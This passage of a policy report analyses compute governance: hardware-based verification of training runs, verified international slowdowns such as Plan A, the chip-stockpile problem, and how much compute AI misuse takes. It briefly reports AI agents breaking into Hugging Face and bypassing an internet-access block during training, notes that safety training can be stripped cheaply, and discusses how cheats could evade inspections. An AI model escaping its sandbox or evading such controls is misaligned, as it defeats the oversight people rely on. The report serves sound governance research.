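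| Design | What the inspector learns | What the checking system has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | The chip's identity and reply times |
| Chip count | How many chips someone owns or rents | Registry entries or cloud bills |
| Compute total | How many operations a run or customer used | Chip-hours, or counters inside the chips |
| Type of workload | Whether the chips are training AI or doing something else | Power use, network traffic and chip activity |
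| Proof that a rule was kept | Yes or no | Possibly the model, its training data and the code |

The first four designs reveal progressively more. The last reveals the least to the inspector, but the checking system may need access to everything, so the developer's privacy depends on that system not leaking.

A regulator should normally use the design that reveals the least while still providing the information it needs. Enforcing an export licence may require only a chip's location, while enforcing a reporting threshold may require only the total amount of computation. Some of the counters needed to measure that total already exist, and Nvidia's H100 counts its own operations. But Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for metering against a determined cheat, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

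Guessing the type of workload can harm bystanders as well as reveal more. According to Ansari, classifiers have identified AI training from cluster data with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are large training runs, and the classifier is wrong about 5% of those runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five in six flagged jobs would lead to customers being questioned for no reason.

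### Logging training runs and inspecting a sample

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a four-step method that lets an inspector check how a developer trained a model without seeing the model itself.

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip copies the part of the model the chip is working on to the owner's storage. It also computes a hash, a short code that identifies the copy without revealing its contents, and stores the hash where the owner can't alter it.
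2. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. The inspector gets only hashes of the transcript.
3. The inspector chooses chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes. The owner has to match each hash to a transcript.
4. The owner loads the real transcript into a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The cluster repeats a few stretches of the training to see whether they give nearly the same result, and then runs a program that checks the rule.

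The inspector learns whether the transcript looks genuine and whether the run broke the rule, which might concern total compute, the training data or the model's score on a test.

Sampling keeps the number of inspections down. Suppose that a forbidden run uses a share m of an owner's chips for a year, and that a proportion s of chips have saved at least one snapshot by the time of each monthly inspection. To catch the run with probability p, the inspector has to check about n chips a year, where

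n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − m × s)

If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, s is 95%. A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a year at full speed, or 4% of a stock of 100,000. Checking 60 chips a year would then catch it nine times out of ten. Shavit's figures for other cases, with the same 90% chance, are:

| Size of run (FLOP) | Checks a year among 100,000 chips | Checks a year among 10 million chips |
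|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ (PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

The scheme therefore takes little effort for very large runs but is impractical for small ones. Also, a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit does not prove a violation, so the inspector can count on catching only runs that reach about twice the limit.

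Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could catch a training run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Shavit's estimate assumes a world stock of AI compute about twice that of January 2026. If the stock doubles every year, the number of inspectors would have to double every year too, unless the size of the runs they were looking for grew as fast.

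The inspector has to trust the firmware, the chipmaker that signed it, the registry and the neutral cluster. The scheme also depends on a test for forged transcripts, which Shavit left as an open problem. Researchers had already fooled earlier methods for proving how a model was trained, and a developer hiding a forbidden run might spend more on the forgery than on the training. One defence is to make developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. This is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its training data during training.

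Nobody has built the whole system. Running it would require pauses while chips save snapshots, storage for intermediate versions of the model that can each take up terabytes, and computing time to repeat parts of the training. Shavit gives no total for this overhead, but notes that developers would accept 1% much more readily than 20%.

The scheme leaves personal computers alone because Shavit thought that policing what individuals do on their own machines would be ethically unacceptable. Organisations with data-centre chips would have less privacy than the size limit suggests. An inspector who finds a snapshot can't tell whether it came from a large run or a small one, so owners would have to keep transcripts of their small runs as well. Because AI training is hard to tell from other heavy computing, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging, and a developer could then hide a run on those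 chips.

### Confidential computing

Cloud customers can already use confidential computing to keep their provider from reading their data. The hardware isolates a program and its data from whoever operates the machine, and signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the software it loaded. A developer could use attestations to show a regulator that it ran an agreed safety test, or that it trained a model with a particular program and data.

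Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that at first the developer would give auditors detailed logs to check by hand, which would reveal a lot. Later, software running inside the protected area could do the check and report only the result. Either way, an attestation covers only the work the developer chose to run in this mode. It can't prevent the developer from training another model on other chips, or show that the developer hasn't done so.

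The regulator has to trust the companies that make the processors and assume that nobody has physically attacked the hardware. That assumption is weak here because the developer under inspection may own the machine. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University have attacked the protected areas of Intel's processors by placing a device on the memory connection. Intel (2025) responded that its technology is still not meant to prevent such physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne think the protection may still be enough for domestic regulation, since a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to break it. A rival government would have far more resources for such an effort and less to fear.

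Support for confidential computing on AI chips has improved quickly. In April 2025 Nvidia had released only an early version, limited to a single server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured an overhead of under 1% for well-configured work on one chip and 10–13% for training on eight chips, which must encrypt everything they exchange. If the overhead were the same at full scale, it would add $14–18 million to the $140 million rental bill for a run of 10²⁶ operations. But the paper tested at most eight chips, far fewer than such a run needs.

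The overhead may also grow with faster chips. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that confidential mode barely affected the chip's arithmetic, but the same software for serving users lost about 10% of its performance on one Blackwell card and about 26% on a much faster one. Data must pass between the protected computer and the chip one transfer at a time, so a faster chip spends more of its time waiting. The paper proposes software changes that recover some of the loss.

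### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince another person that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer could prove, for example, that its secret model reached a certain score on a safety test. In principle, this is the most attractive option because the regulator would rely on mathematics rather than on the developer's hardware.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work for language models. The developer first commits to a model by sending the auditor a cryptographic code that fixes the model without revealing it. The auditor chooses the test questions only after that, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then proves what score the committed model gets, and the auditor checks the proof in under half a second. Generating the proof took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion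 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Those times cover only the model's main operations, which were tested separately, and the proof applies to a copy of the model whose numbers the developer has rounded to simplify the mathematics.

This is fast enough to be useful, but it only proves something about the finished model, not how the developer trained it, so it couldn't show that a run stayed below 10²⁶ operations. Proving the training itself is far slower. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI and argues for building the checks into hardware instead.

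A proof also can't make up for a bad test. If a model hid an ability, the proof would simply certify the misleading score.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data going in or out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could count operations, check rules and sign the results. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys, and might also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

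Guarantee processors in different machines could combine their records, and the inspector might then learn only that a developer trained a model with less than an agreed amount of compute. The same hardware could confirm a test score or make a model's files readable only on approved devices.

Petrie and colleagues admit that the devices can't detect intentions. If someone uses AI to search software for security holes, for example, the devices can't distinguish a plan to repair the holes from a plan to exploit them. So even the most sophisticated proposal doesn't answer the adviser's objection to policing uses, except where a dangerous use involves a recognisably different computation.

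Each party would have to trust that nobody had put a back door in the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing its design, scanning randomly chosen chips to check that they match it, and perhaps using three processors from different makers that decide by majority vote. The enclosure is harder to secure. IBM and a company called Private Machines sell small security devices with the highest rating under the US standard for such hardware. Nobody has publicly broken the current ones, but it isn't clear that they would withstand an attack by a government. AI chips are also harder to seal than these devices because they give off much more heat.

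Engineers have built a prototype that monitors a chip's power use, but not a complete FlexHEG device. Petrie and Aarne treat a cost increase of 1–2% as the most that developers would normally accept, or 5% if regulation required it. These are design targets, and nobody yet knows what the device would cost. The time needed is easier to estimate, and Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change the leading chip designs, then another 2.7–3.9 years before older chips are no longer useful for frontier work. If chipmakers started in January 2027, the transition would end between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Replacing the network cards in existing servers would be quicker, but cheats could disconnect an added part more easily than one built into the chip.

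The guarantee processor has a verification mode, which produces evidence that the owner can show to others, and an enforcement mode, which blocks work that breaks the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might have to install an update every few months or stop working, and whoever signs the updates could then change the rules for every chip. They acknowledge that a worldwide system of this kind would have significant potential for abuse. They say that verification alone would give governments no new coercive power, and that determined states can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. This is only partly convincing, because governments that can already carry out expensive surveillance will probably do more of it once it becomes cheap.

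### Limits to write into law

Officials may well want more information than they need to enforce a rule, and a privacy-preserving design protects nobody if the government chooses a more revealing one. The law that creates the tools should therefore limit what they can reveal.

Its scope could depend on both the type of chip and the size of the cluster. Shavit distinguishes data-centre chips from gaming cards partly by how fast they exchange data with other chips, because gaming doesn't require that speed. A definition that included this would be harder to evade than one based on arithmetic speed alone, although new methods for training with little communication will weaken it. The lapsed US reporting rule also covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. An ordinary American socket can power about two H100s, so even a threshold of 1,000 would be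 far above a home computer.

Limits on how long anyone may keep records matter most for logs. If inspectors check chips every month, developers have little reason to keep full transcripts for years, and a store of old training data would attract thieves. The law could require developers to delete transcripts a few months after an inspection and let the regulator keep only the hashes. But nobody could then reconstruct a run if its model turned out to be dangerous two years later. Exempting the few largest runs from deletion would reduce privacy only slightly.

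Splitting control among several key holders would make abuse harder. Suppose five bodies hold keys, any three together can change a rule or halt chips, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to abuse that power. If they act independently, the chance that at least three would be willing is under 1%. This estimate doesn't hold if one president or party can pressure all five, so some of the holders should be courts, opposition appointees or other governments. Ansari found no prototype of a system that requires several parties to approve a training run, and notes that designers haven't settled what should happen when one of them doesn't answer.

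Expiry dates have to apply to the chips as well as to the statute. If a chip stops working unless it receives a new permit, officials can shut down its owner by doing nothing. If the restrictions lapse unless the key holders renew them, the owner is safer, but a deadlock among the key holders could end a slowdown by accident. Legislators could choose different defaults for different powers. A power to halt chips might lapse every few months unless three key holders renewed it, while a duty to keep hashed logs, which is much harder to abuse, could run for several years.

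## Using the tools to slow AI development if alignment is hard

Developers can stop training their own models at any time, without a registry or compute threshold. Two leading developers did so for a while in 2026, which suggests that compute governance isn't necessary for some of the benefits it would bring if alignment is hard.

### What companies stopped on their own

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed a block on internet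 access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

The executives who ordered the pauses already controlled the chips, so no regulator had to find a data centre or measure a training run. A government could probably arrange a short halt in much the same way. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so if Congress gave officials the power to order a halt, they could reach most of the relevant people by phone. Chip tracking would add little to a halt of a few weeks in one country.

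The pauses were also narrow. Each company chose what to stop and when to restart, outsiders could not verify its claims, and its rivals could continue. In February Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

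More than 1,200 AI company employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July. Their companies could already stop on their own, so the tools they asked for must be meant to make sure that other companies and countries have stopped too. People can do some of this without special hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside them, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An evaluator at OpenAI could confirm a pause there, but not at a laboratory that hadn't invited one.

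Compute governance matters most for a slowdown that rivals have to keep to for years. If alignment difficulty is at level 6 or higher on the ten-level scale, a slowdown of a few weeks would achieve very little.

### The steps of a verified slowdown

| Step | Tools that help | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a limit | Reporting thresholds, which supply a unit and a number | A law or treaty that caps training |
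| Find the large clusters | Registries, location checks, customer checks | A registry that covers every country's chips |
| Verify what they do | Training logs, confidential computing, guarantee processors | A complete system that anyone has built and attacked |
| Detect hidden clusters | Registries, power data, whistleblowers, spies | Good records of chips sold before tracking began |
| Respond to a breach | Chip export bans, cloud cut-offs, expiring chip permits | A response that works on a state that already has its chips |

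A slowdown fails if any one of these steps fails. In the worked example, the tools had a 25% chance of existing, working and being used when governments needed them. Five independent steps would produce that figure if each had about a 76% chance of success. If four had an 80% chance and the response to a breach only 30%, the overall chance would be about 12%, which is below the break-even point of 13.5%. The steps aren't independent, since a government that has signed a treaty will probably also pay for inspectors, so these odds are a little too low. But spending more on the easy steps can't make up for a very weak one.

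The first step is mostly diplomacy, although what diplomats can agree to depends partly on how compliance can be checked. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that near-term research and state policy can make later agreements more likely by reducing their cost and the security worries they cause. He also expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. Negotiators might exempt military systems altogether, but an army could then train a frontier model under the exemption. A workable treaty would probably have to exempt the weapons but still cover the data centres that train their models.

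### Checking that a data centre isn't training

A first freeze would probably let data centres keep serving customers, since few people would want to shut down every AI product. Inspectors would then have to distinguish serving from training. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verification, argues that totals such as a model's training compute or the share of chips used for training are not enough to catch a determined cheat.

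Inspectors could make training difficult by limiting communication between racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. Racks that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to all its parameters, while racks that serve users mostly send and receive text. Inspectors could remove the fast network that connects the racks and cap the traffic on the ordinary one. With a cap of 10 megabytes per second per rack, sending one update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours, and training needs many thousands of updates.

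A cheat could send fewer and smaller updates. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, compressed their updates 146-fold and sent them only once every 30 steps. If the same method worked for a trillion parameters and each step took ten seconds, a capped rack would compute for five minutes and then spend about 46 minutes sending the result. Training would take about ten times as long, which is a useful delay but might not be enough. If a cheat could hide a thousandth of the world's chips elsewhere, inspectors would want the cap to slow training about a thousandfold, because otherwise the monitored data centres would be the better place to cheat. Covenant-72B was also small and used only about 20 groups of chips, so nobody knows how well the method works in a data centre with thousands of racks.

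Wiping each rack's memory regularly would make this cheat harder, because the rack would lose any data it hadn't sent. In an early test, the engineering firm Amodo Design took about a day to wipe a rack and prove it had done so, and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. The method would have to become much faster before a commercial data centre could use it.

Inspectors could also record the traffic and have a small separate computer repeat a random sample of the work, to check that a permitted model produced the answers. If the computer repeats one job in a thousand, a developer who runs 1,000 forbidden jobs has a 63% chance of being caught, and one who runs 3,000 has a 95% chance. If the inspector owns the computer, it might leak customers' messages and the developer's methods. But if the developer owns it, the inspector can't be sure what program it ran. Researchers have proposed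 solutions, such as strict limits on how much data each job may use, but haven't tested them at scale.

### Finding the chips that nobody declared

Plan A, the proposal for the US and China to regulate AI together, includes an estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of the world's existing AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that most chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a small city, and that inspectors could trace most of the rest through Nvidia's and TSMC's sales records. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on Plan A, gives a similar figure of about 99% for the compute in large data centres that countries could declare. Both figures come from the same team, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

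The remaining 1.5% of January 2026's stock would be 225,000 H100 equivalents, enough for about seven training runs of 10²⁶ operations every 90 days if one owner controlled all the missing chips.

Plan A doesn't expect a covert project to overtake the deal. Its scenario includes a covert Chinese project with about 500,000 H100 equivalents, or 0.25% of the 200 million in the world by 2029. Plan A calculates that this project would need more than ten years to start a runaway improvement in AI, because it would have so much less compute than the legal projects. A reader objected that the legal projects were only a year away from the same point when the pause began. The reply was that a project with a tiny share of the compute moves very slowly, even with public algorithms. One author still puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force its members to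 react, at around 20%.

As the world builds more chips, inspectors have to account for a larger share of them to find a project of the same size. To rule out a hidden cluster of 500,000 chips, they have to account for 99.75% of all chips if there are 200 million, and 99.975% if there are 2 billion. A cheat could also scatter chips among many small sites, but the largest successful training run of that kind so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten.

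### Three designs

MIRI's research agenda left most of the design of its Off Switch open, but a halt would end only when researchers had good reason to think AI development could resume safely. In November 2025, MIRI followed the agenda with a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²².

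*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, written mostly by independent researchers, proposes a "Pause Button" that would temporarily stop training runs above a compute threshold. Its authors divide the means into technical controls, traceability and regulation, and think the system would probably collapse if any one of them were missing. Some technical controls would be built into the chips. A chip might stop after a set number of operations unless it received a new licence, or connect at high speed only to a fixed group of other chips. The authors suggest that a panel of experts should keep revising the threshold. When a new model matches an older one's test scores with less compute, the panel would lower the threshold accordingly, with a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

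In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, which presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the US and China declare their compute and stop all new training runs while they negotiate. They then let training resume in data centres that each side can inspect, under a joint ceiling on how capable models may become, and they raise the ceiling together. Companies publish their algorithms but keep their finished models secret. Development pauses again in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

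| | Off Switch | Pause Button | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 10²⁴ operations per run in MIRI's draft treaty | A compute threshold that experts keep revising | A rising ceiling on capability |
| World's stock of compute | Governments might control it | Governments might cap chip production | Keeps growing |
| Duration | Possibly decades | Temporary | About a decade |
| Readiness | Design still open | Some chip-based controls not ready | Monitoring equipment 1–2 years away |

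MIRI's limit is so low that DeepSeek V3 exceeded it more than threefold in 2024. That leaves a wide gap between legal and dangerous runs, so a small breach shouldn't be fatal. But about 325 H100s could reach the limit in 90 days, so inspectors would have to watch ordinary companies' server rooms. If the missing 1.5% of chips were all available to cheats, they could do nearly 700 runs at the limit every 90 days. Inspectors could catch a run ten or a hundred times larger much more easily, so the treaty might still prevent dangerous runs even if people often broke it on a small scale.

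The Pause Button cites a forecast that leading companies could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027–2028, but it admits that chip-based controls are among the least ready tools. Those controls would probably not be in place before late 2030, so a pause in 2028 would have to rely on registries, inspectors and legal orders.

Plan A could be ready sooner, because its monitoring equipment would go into data centres rather than chips. Kokotajlo puts the initial cost at a few billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. If engineers started in January 2027 and needed two years, they would finish at about the end of 2028, which is his median estimate for when AI takes over all AI research. That leaves almost no time for delays, and governments would have to pay for the work before they had agreed to use it.

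### How long the deal has to last

Thomas Larsen, one of Plan A's authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one. The team limits the slowdown mainly because it doesn't expect the treaty to survive. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted about thirty years in total, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran broke down within a few years. One author estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously degrade within ten years. If that risk stayed constant, the slowdown would have a 25% chance of surviving for twenty years and about a 12% chance of surviving for thirty, so a halt that needs decades would probably not last long enough.

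MIRI might reply that those decades may be necessary. Kokotajlo partly agrees, because he thinks ten years probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the alignment research. Plan A therefore depends on huge numbers of expert-level AI systems doing the research inside secure data centres. If those systems are subtly misaligned, their research may be worthless or harmful. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the authors' advice to prefer a full stop over their plan to the extent that one thinks a treaty would be stable and that more capable AI would help little with safety or be too dangerous to use.

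The team puts the chance of a deal like Plan A at only 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with one. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that good verification doesn't settle who keeps the technological lead, and that Washington is least likely to make the concessions Beijing most wants. An agreement couldn't work without better monitoring equipment, but if he is right, that equipment won't be enough to produce one.

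### Work that moves elsewhere

A slowdown that covers only some developers may let the others take the lead. It can also push the developers it covers towards work that the limit doesn't restrict. A company that can't start a larger training run could use its idle chips to look for better algorithms, and then train a stronger model without exceeding the limit. Kokotajlo suggests a rule to address this, under which a company might have to use 80% of its compute to serve customers and could use only 20% for research and development. Enforcing this rule would require the same checks on how chips are used as enforcing a freeze on training.

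Some critics of Plan A are more worried that somebody may publish a learning method so efficient that a small laboratory could train a dangerous system with few chips. Limits on large clusters wouldn't prevent this. Plan A's defenders answer that most progress in algorithms depends on testing ideas at large scale. That may be true, but outsiders can't easily check it, because companies keep most of their recent progress secret.

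Kokotajlo now thinks that the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow them too. That seems plausible while Chinese developers are well behind. But they can't overtake American companies by copying them, only catch up, so the American lead sets a rough limit on how long the US could slow down alone. To keep going slowly after that, the US would need an agreement with China or would have to accept falling behind. Monitoring equipment in American data centres would make an agreement easier to reach, since the US could show China that it had already complied.

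### Safety research under a cap

A simple cap on compute also stops researchers from training the models they need to study. Findings about today's models may not apply to very different later ones, so a pause that comes too early could produce years of research on the wrong systems. A long slowdown allows developers to use safer but less efficient methods. For example, they can keep models that reason in text that people can read and monitor, and ban models whose reasoning people can't read, even if those models need less compute. But this works only if developers are allowed extra compute to make up for the lower efficiency.

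One of Plan A's authors has estimated the odds of a great future for humanity in three situations. The estimate is 95% for a ten-year slowdown that follows Plan A, assuming everybody carries it out well. It falls to 50% for ten years of harsh compute caps with no exceptions for safety research, and to 20% for no slowdown. These numbers are one person's judgement, not the output of a model, and that person helped design the plan with the highest estimate.

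By this estimate, a crude slowdown adds 30 percentage points and a well-managed one adds 75, so more than half of the benefit of a well-managed slowdown depends on the management. If the 100 units of avoided harm in the worked example describe a well-managed slowdown, a crude one would avoid only 40. The value of building the tools would then fall from +4.25 to −0.25, slightly worse than doing nothing. The same author thinks a naive slowdown is probably still better than none, but one that comes too early or is badly run could do net harm by using up political support and the leading developers' advantage.

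Exceptions for safety research are also hard to apply, because somebody has to decide whether an experiment is safety research or an attempt to build a stronger model, and the same experiment can be both. An official can't tell just from the number of operations a run used. Plan A proposes making nearly all research public so that outside experts and rival companies can judge it.

Publishing everything also helps anyone running a covert project. The same author has compared three levels of openness, again by personal estimate:

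| Policy | Progress that covert projects could use | Safety-relevant information that outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| All training code and algorithms public | 38% | 90% |
| Selected auditors publish filtered reports | 24% | 40% |
| Auditors send out almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

The middle option protects only 14 percentage points more of the progress than full openness, but outsiders lose more than half of the information, so it looks worse than it first appears. An inspector who never sees the research would be enough for a simple cap, but the most useful slowdowns don't fit well with the most private designs.

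### The stockpile problem

If governments limit training but companies keep buying chips, the chips accumulate. When the limit ends, developers can use them all at once, and AI may advance much faster than it would have without a pause. Researchers call this stockpile an overhang, or "dry tinder".

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* applies the argument to Plan A. The plan would let compute grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, about five times faster. If the explosion would have taken a year before the deal, the effect is:

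| Growth in compute since the deal | Explosion speeds up by | A year becomes about |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5 times | 10 weeks |
| 100-fold (2033) | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| 10,000-fold (2040) | 625 times | 14 hours |

The fivefold estimate is uncertain, and extending it over four steps makes the last row especially doubtful. But the danger could appear even if the deal didn't collapse completely, because one government might secretly cheat for fear that the other was about to.

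The overhang is a stronger objection for people who think alignment is probably easy, and they are the people the insurance argument most needs to persuade. For someone who thinks an intelligence explosion has a 99% chance of killing everyone, a faster one is hardly worse. Someone who puts the risk without a deal at 10%, and expects limited compute to prevent an explosion, should be very worried about the overhang, because the stockpile could cause the disaster the slowdown was meant to prevent.

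Plan A proposes that the US build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily reach them, and that China build its own in Canada. American chips would keep working only while they received permission messages from China, and Chinese chips would need messages from the US. If the deal failed, each country would destroy its own data centres to keep the other from taking them. Both would then go back to a small reserve of chips in proportion to what they had before.

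Forethought sees three weaknesses in this scheme. First, detecting and proving a breach might take days, by which time an intelligence explosion could be over. Second, the cheating country could meanwhile defend its data centres or disable the shutdown controls. Third, the other country might decide not to act, because destroying the chips would do enormous economic damage without restoring its position in the race. Nuclear deterrence is a poor precedent because it works by making each side afraid to strike first, and this scheme needs each side to be willing to strike. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wipe out much of the world economy.

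The alternative is to limit chip production and let algorithms improve slowly. The stockpile would stop growing, but better algorithms are easier to steal than data centres, and they may produce models whose reasoning people can't read. A Plan A author raised a further problem with the most extreme version, in which governments dismantle the chip industry. A covert project with 100,000 chips would matter little in a world full of data centres, but it might become a serious power if everyone else had given up their chips.

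Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but it argues for starting with limits on hardware. Governments can loosen a cap on chip production later, but they will find it very hard to get rid of thousands of data centres once companies have built them. Advocates of compute governance in general make the same argument for keeping options open. Limiting how many chips factories make would add a tool that registries and reporting thresholds don't provide.

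## Whether the tools limit misuse if alignment is easy

If alignment is easy, AI models will do what their users want, and some users will want to break into computer networks or make weapons. Compute governance tools work by finding or limiting large amounts of computing, so they can help against misuse only when it needs a lot of computing.

### How much computing misuse takes

Someone with bad intentions could train a dangerous model, adapt one that somebody else has trained, or simply run one.

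Training a general-purpose model takes the most compute. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026. If the chips ran at 40% of top speed and cost $2 an hour each, that would take about 1,900 H100s for 90 days and cost about $8 million. A criminal gang would struggle to get that many chips unnoticed if governments tracked chips and cloud providers checked their customers. A reporting threshold would help less, because this run was below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

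Some specialised models take far less compute to train. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP, and that similar tools could play a crucial part in developing biological weapons. One H100 could do AlphaFold's training computation in about three days, for $140.

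Adapting a model is also cheap, especially an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests, but users can retrain them. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a commercial model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. The EU's guidelines impose a developer's duties only on people who modify a model significantly, so a change this small would not trigger them.

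In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports that an attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Each attempt used 100 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. If the price reflects the cost of chips, $46 pays for about 23 H100-hours. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs about 13 H100s just to hold it in memory, but an attacker could rent those for a few hours.

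| Misuse | Computing needed | Chip tracking | Reporting threshold | Customer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a general-purpose model | Thousands of chips for months | Could reveal the cluster | Covers only the largest runs | Could reveal a large rental |
| Training a small biological model | A few chips for days | Little use | No use | Little use |
| Adapting a released model | Often a few dollars' worth | No use | No use | Little use |
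| Running a few copies | A server or two | Little use | No use | Little use |
| Running thousands of copies | Hundreds of chips or more | Could reveal the cluster | No use | Useful if the attacker rents the chips |

Some attackers don't need their own chips. In late 2025, Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign that AI had conducted almost entirely by itself, according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). The attackers used Claude, according to the summary page *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, so the computing ran on machines controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners. A cloud provider checking its customers would have found only Anthropic. Anthropic was much better placed to stop the attackers, because it could monitor and close their accounts.

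Others may prefer models that no company can switch off. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that people on Russian-language hacking forums discuss how easily they can get around GLM-5.2's safeguards.

A more recent AISI test gives a rough idea of how much computing a harder attack might need. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route to its target. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. That would pay for about 84 H100-hours, or at most 3 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/300,000 of the American states' reporting threshold. AISI had turned off the model's safeguards and there were no human defenders, so a real attack would probably cost more. But even at a hundred times the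 price, it would need far less computing than a training run.

### Why abilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues explain how a dangerous ability that only a few companies have at first can later reach many people. Training gets cheaper as algorithms improve and chips do more operations per dollar. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

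The access effect is that more people can afford a given ability as its cost falls. The performance effect is that everyone, including the leading developers, can get a better model for the same money. So the biggest spenders usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and by the time smaller groups catch up, the leaders have better models. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious users the critical period.

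If the cost of reaching a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, and the leader spent K times as much as a follower can, the follower has to wait

t = log K / log g

years. The price performance of AI chips has doubled about every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. With the standard estimate that algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, g is about 4. For an ability that first appeared in a $140 million training run:

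| Follower's budget | Wait |
|---|---|
| $14 million | 1.7 years |
| $1.4 million | 3.3 years |
| $140,000 | 5 years |

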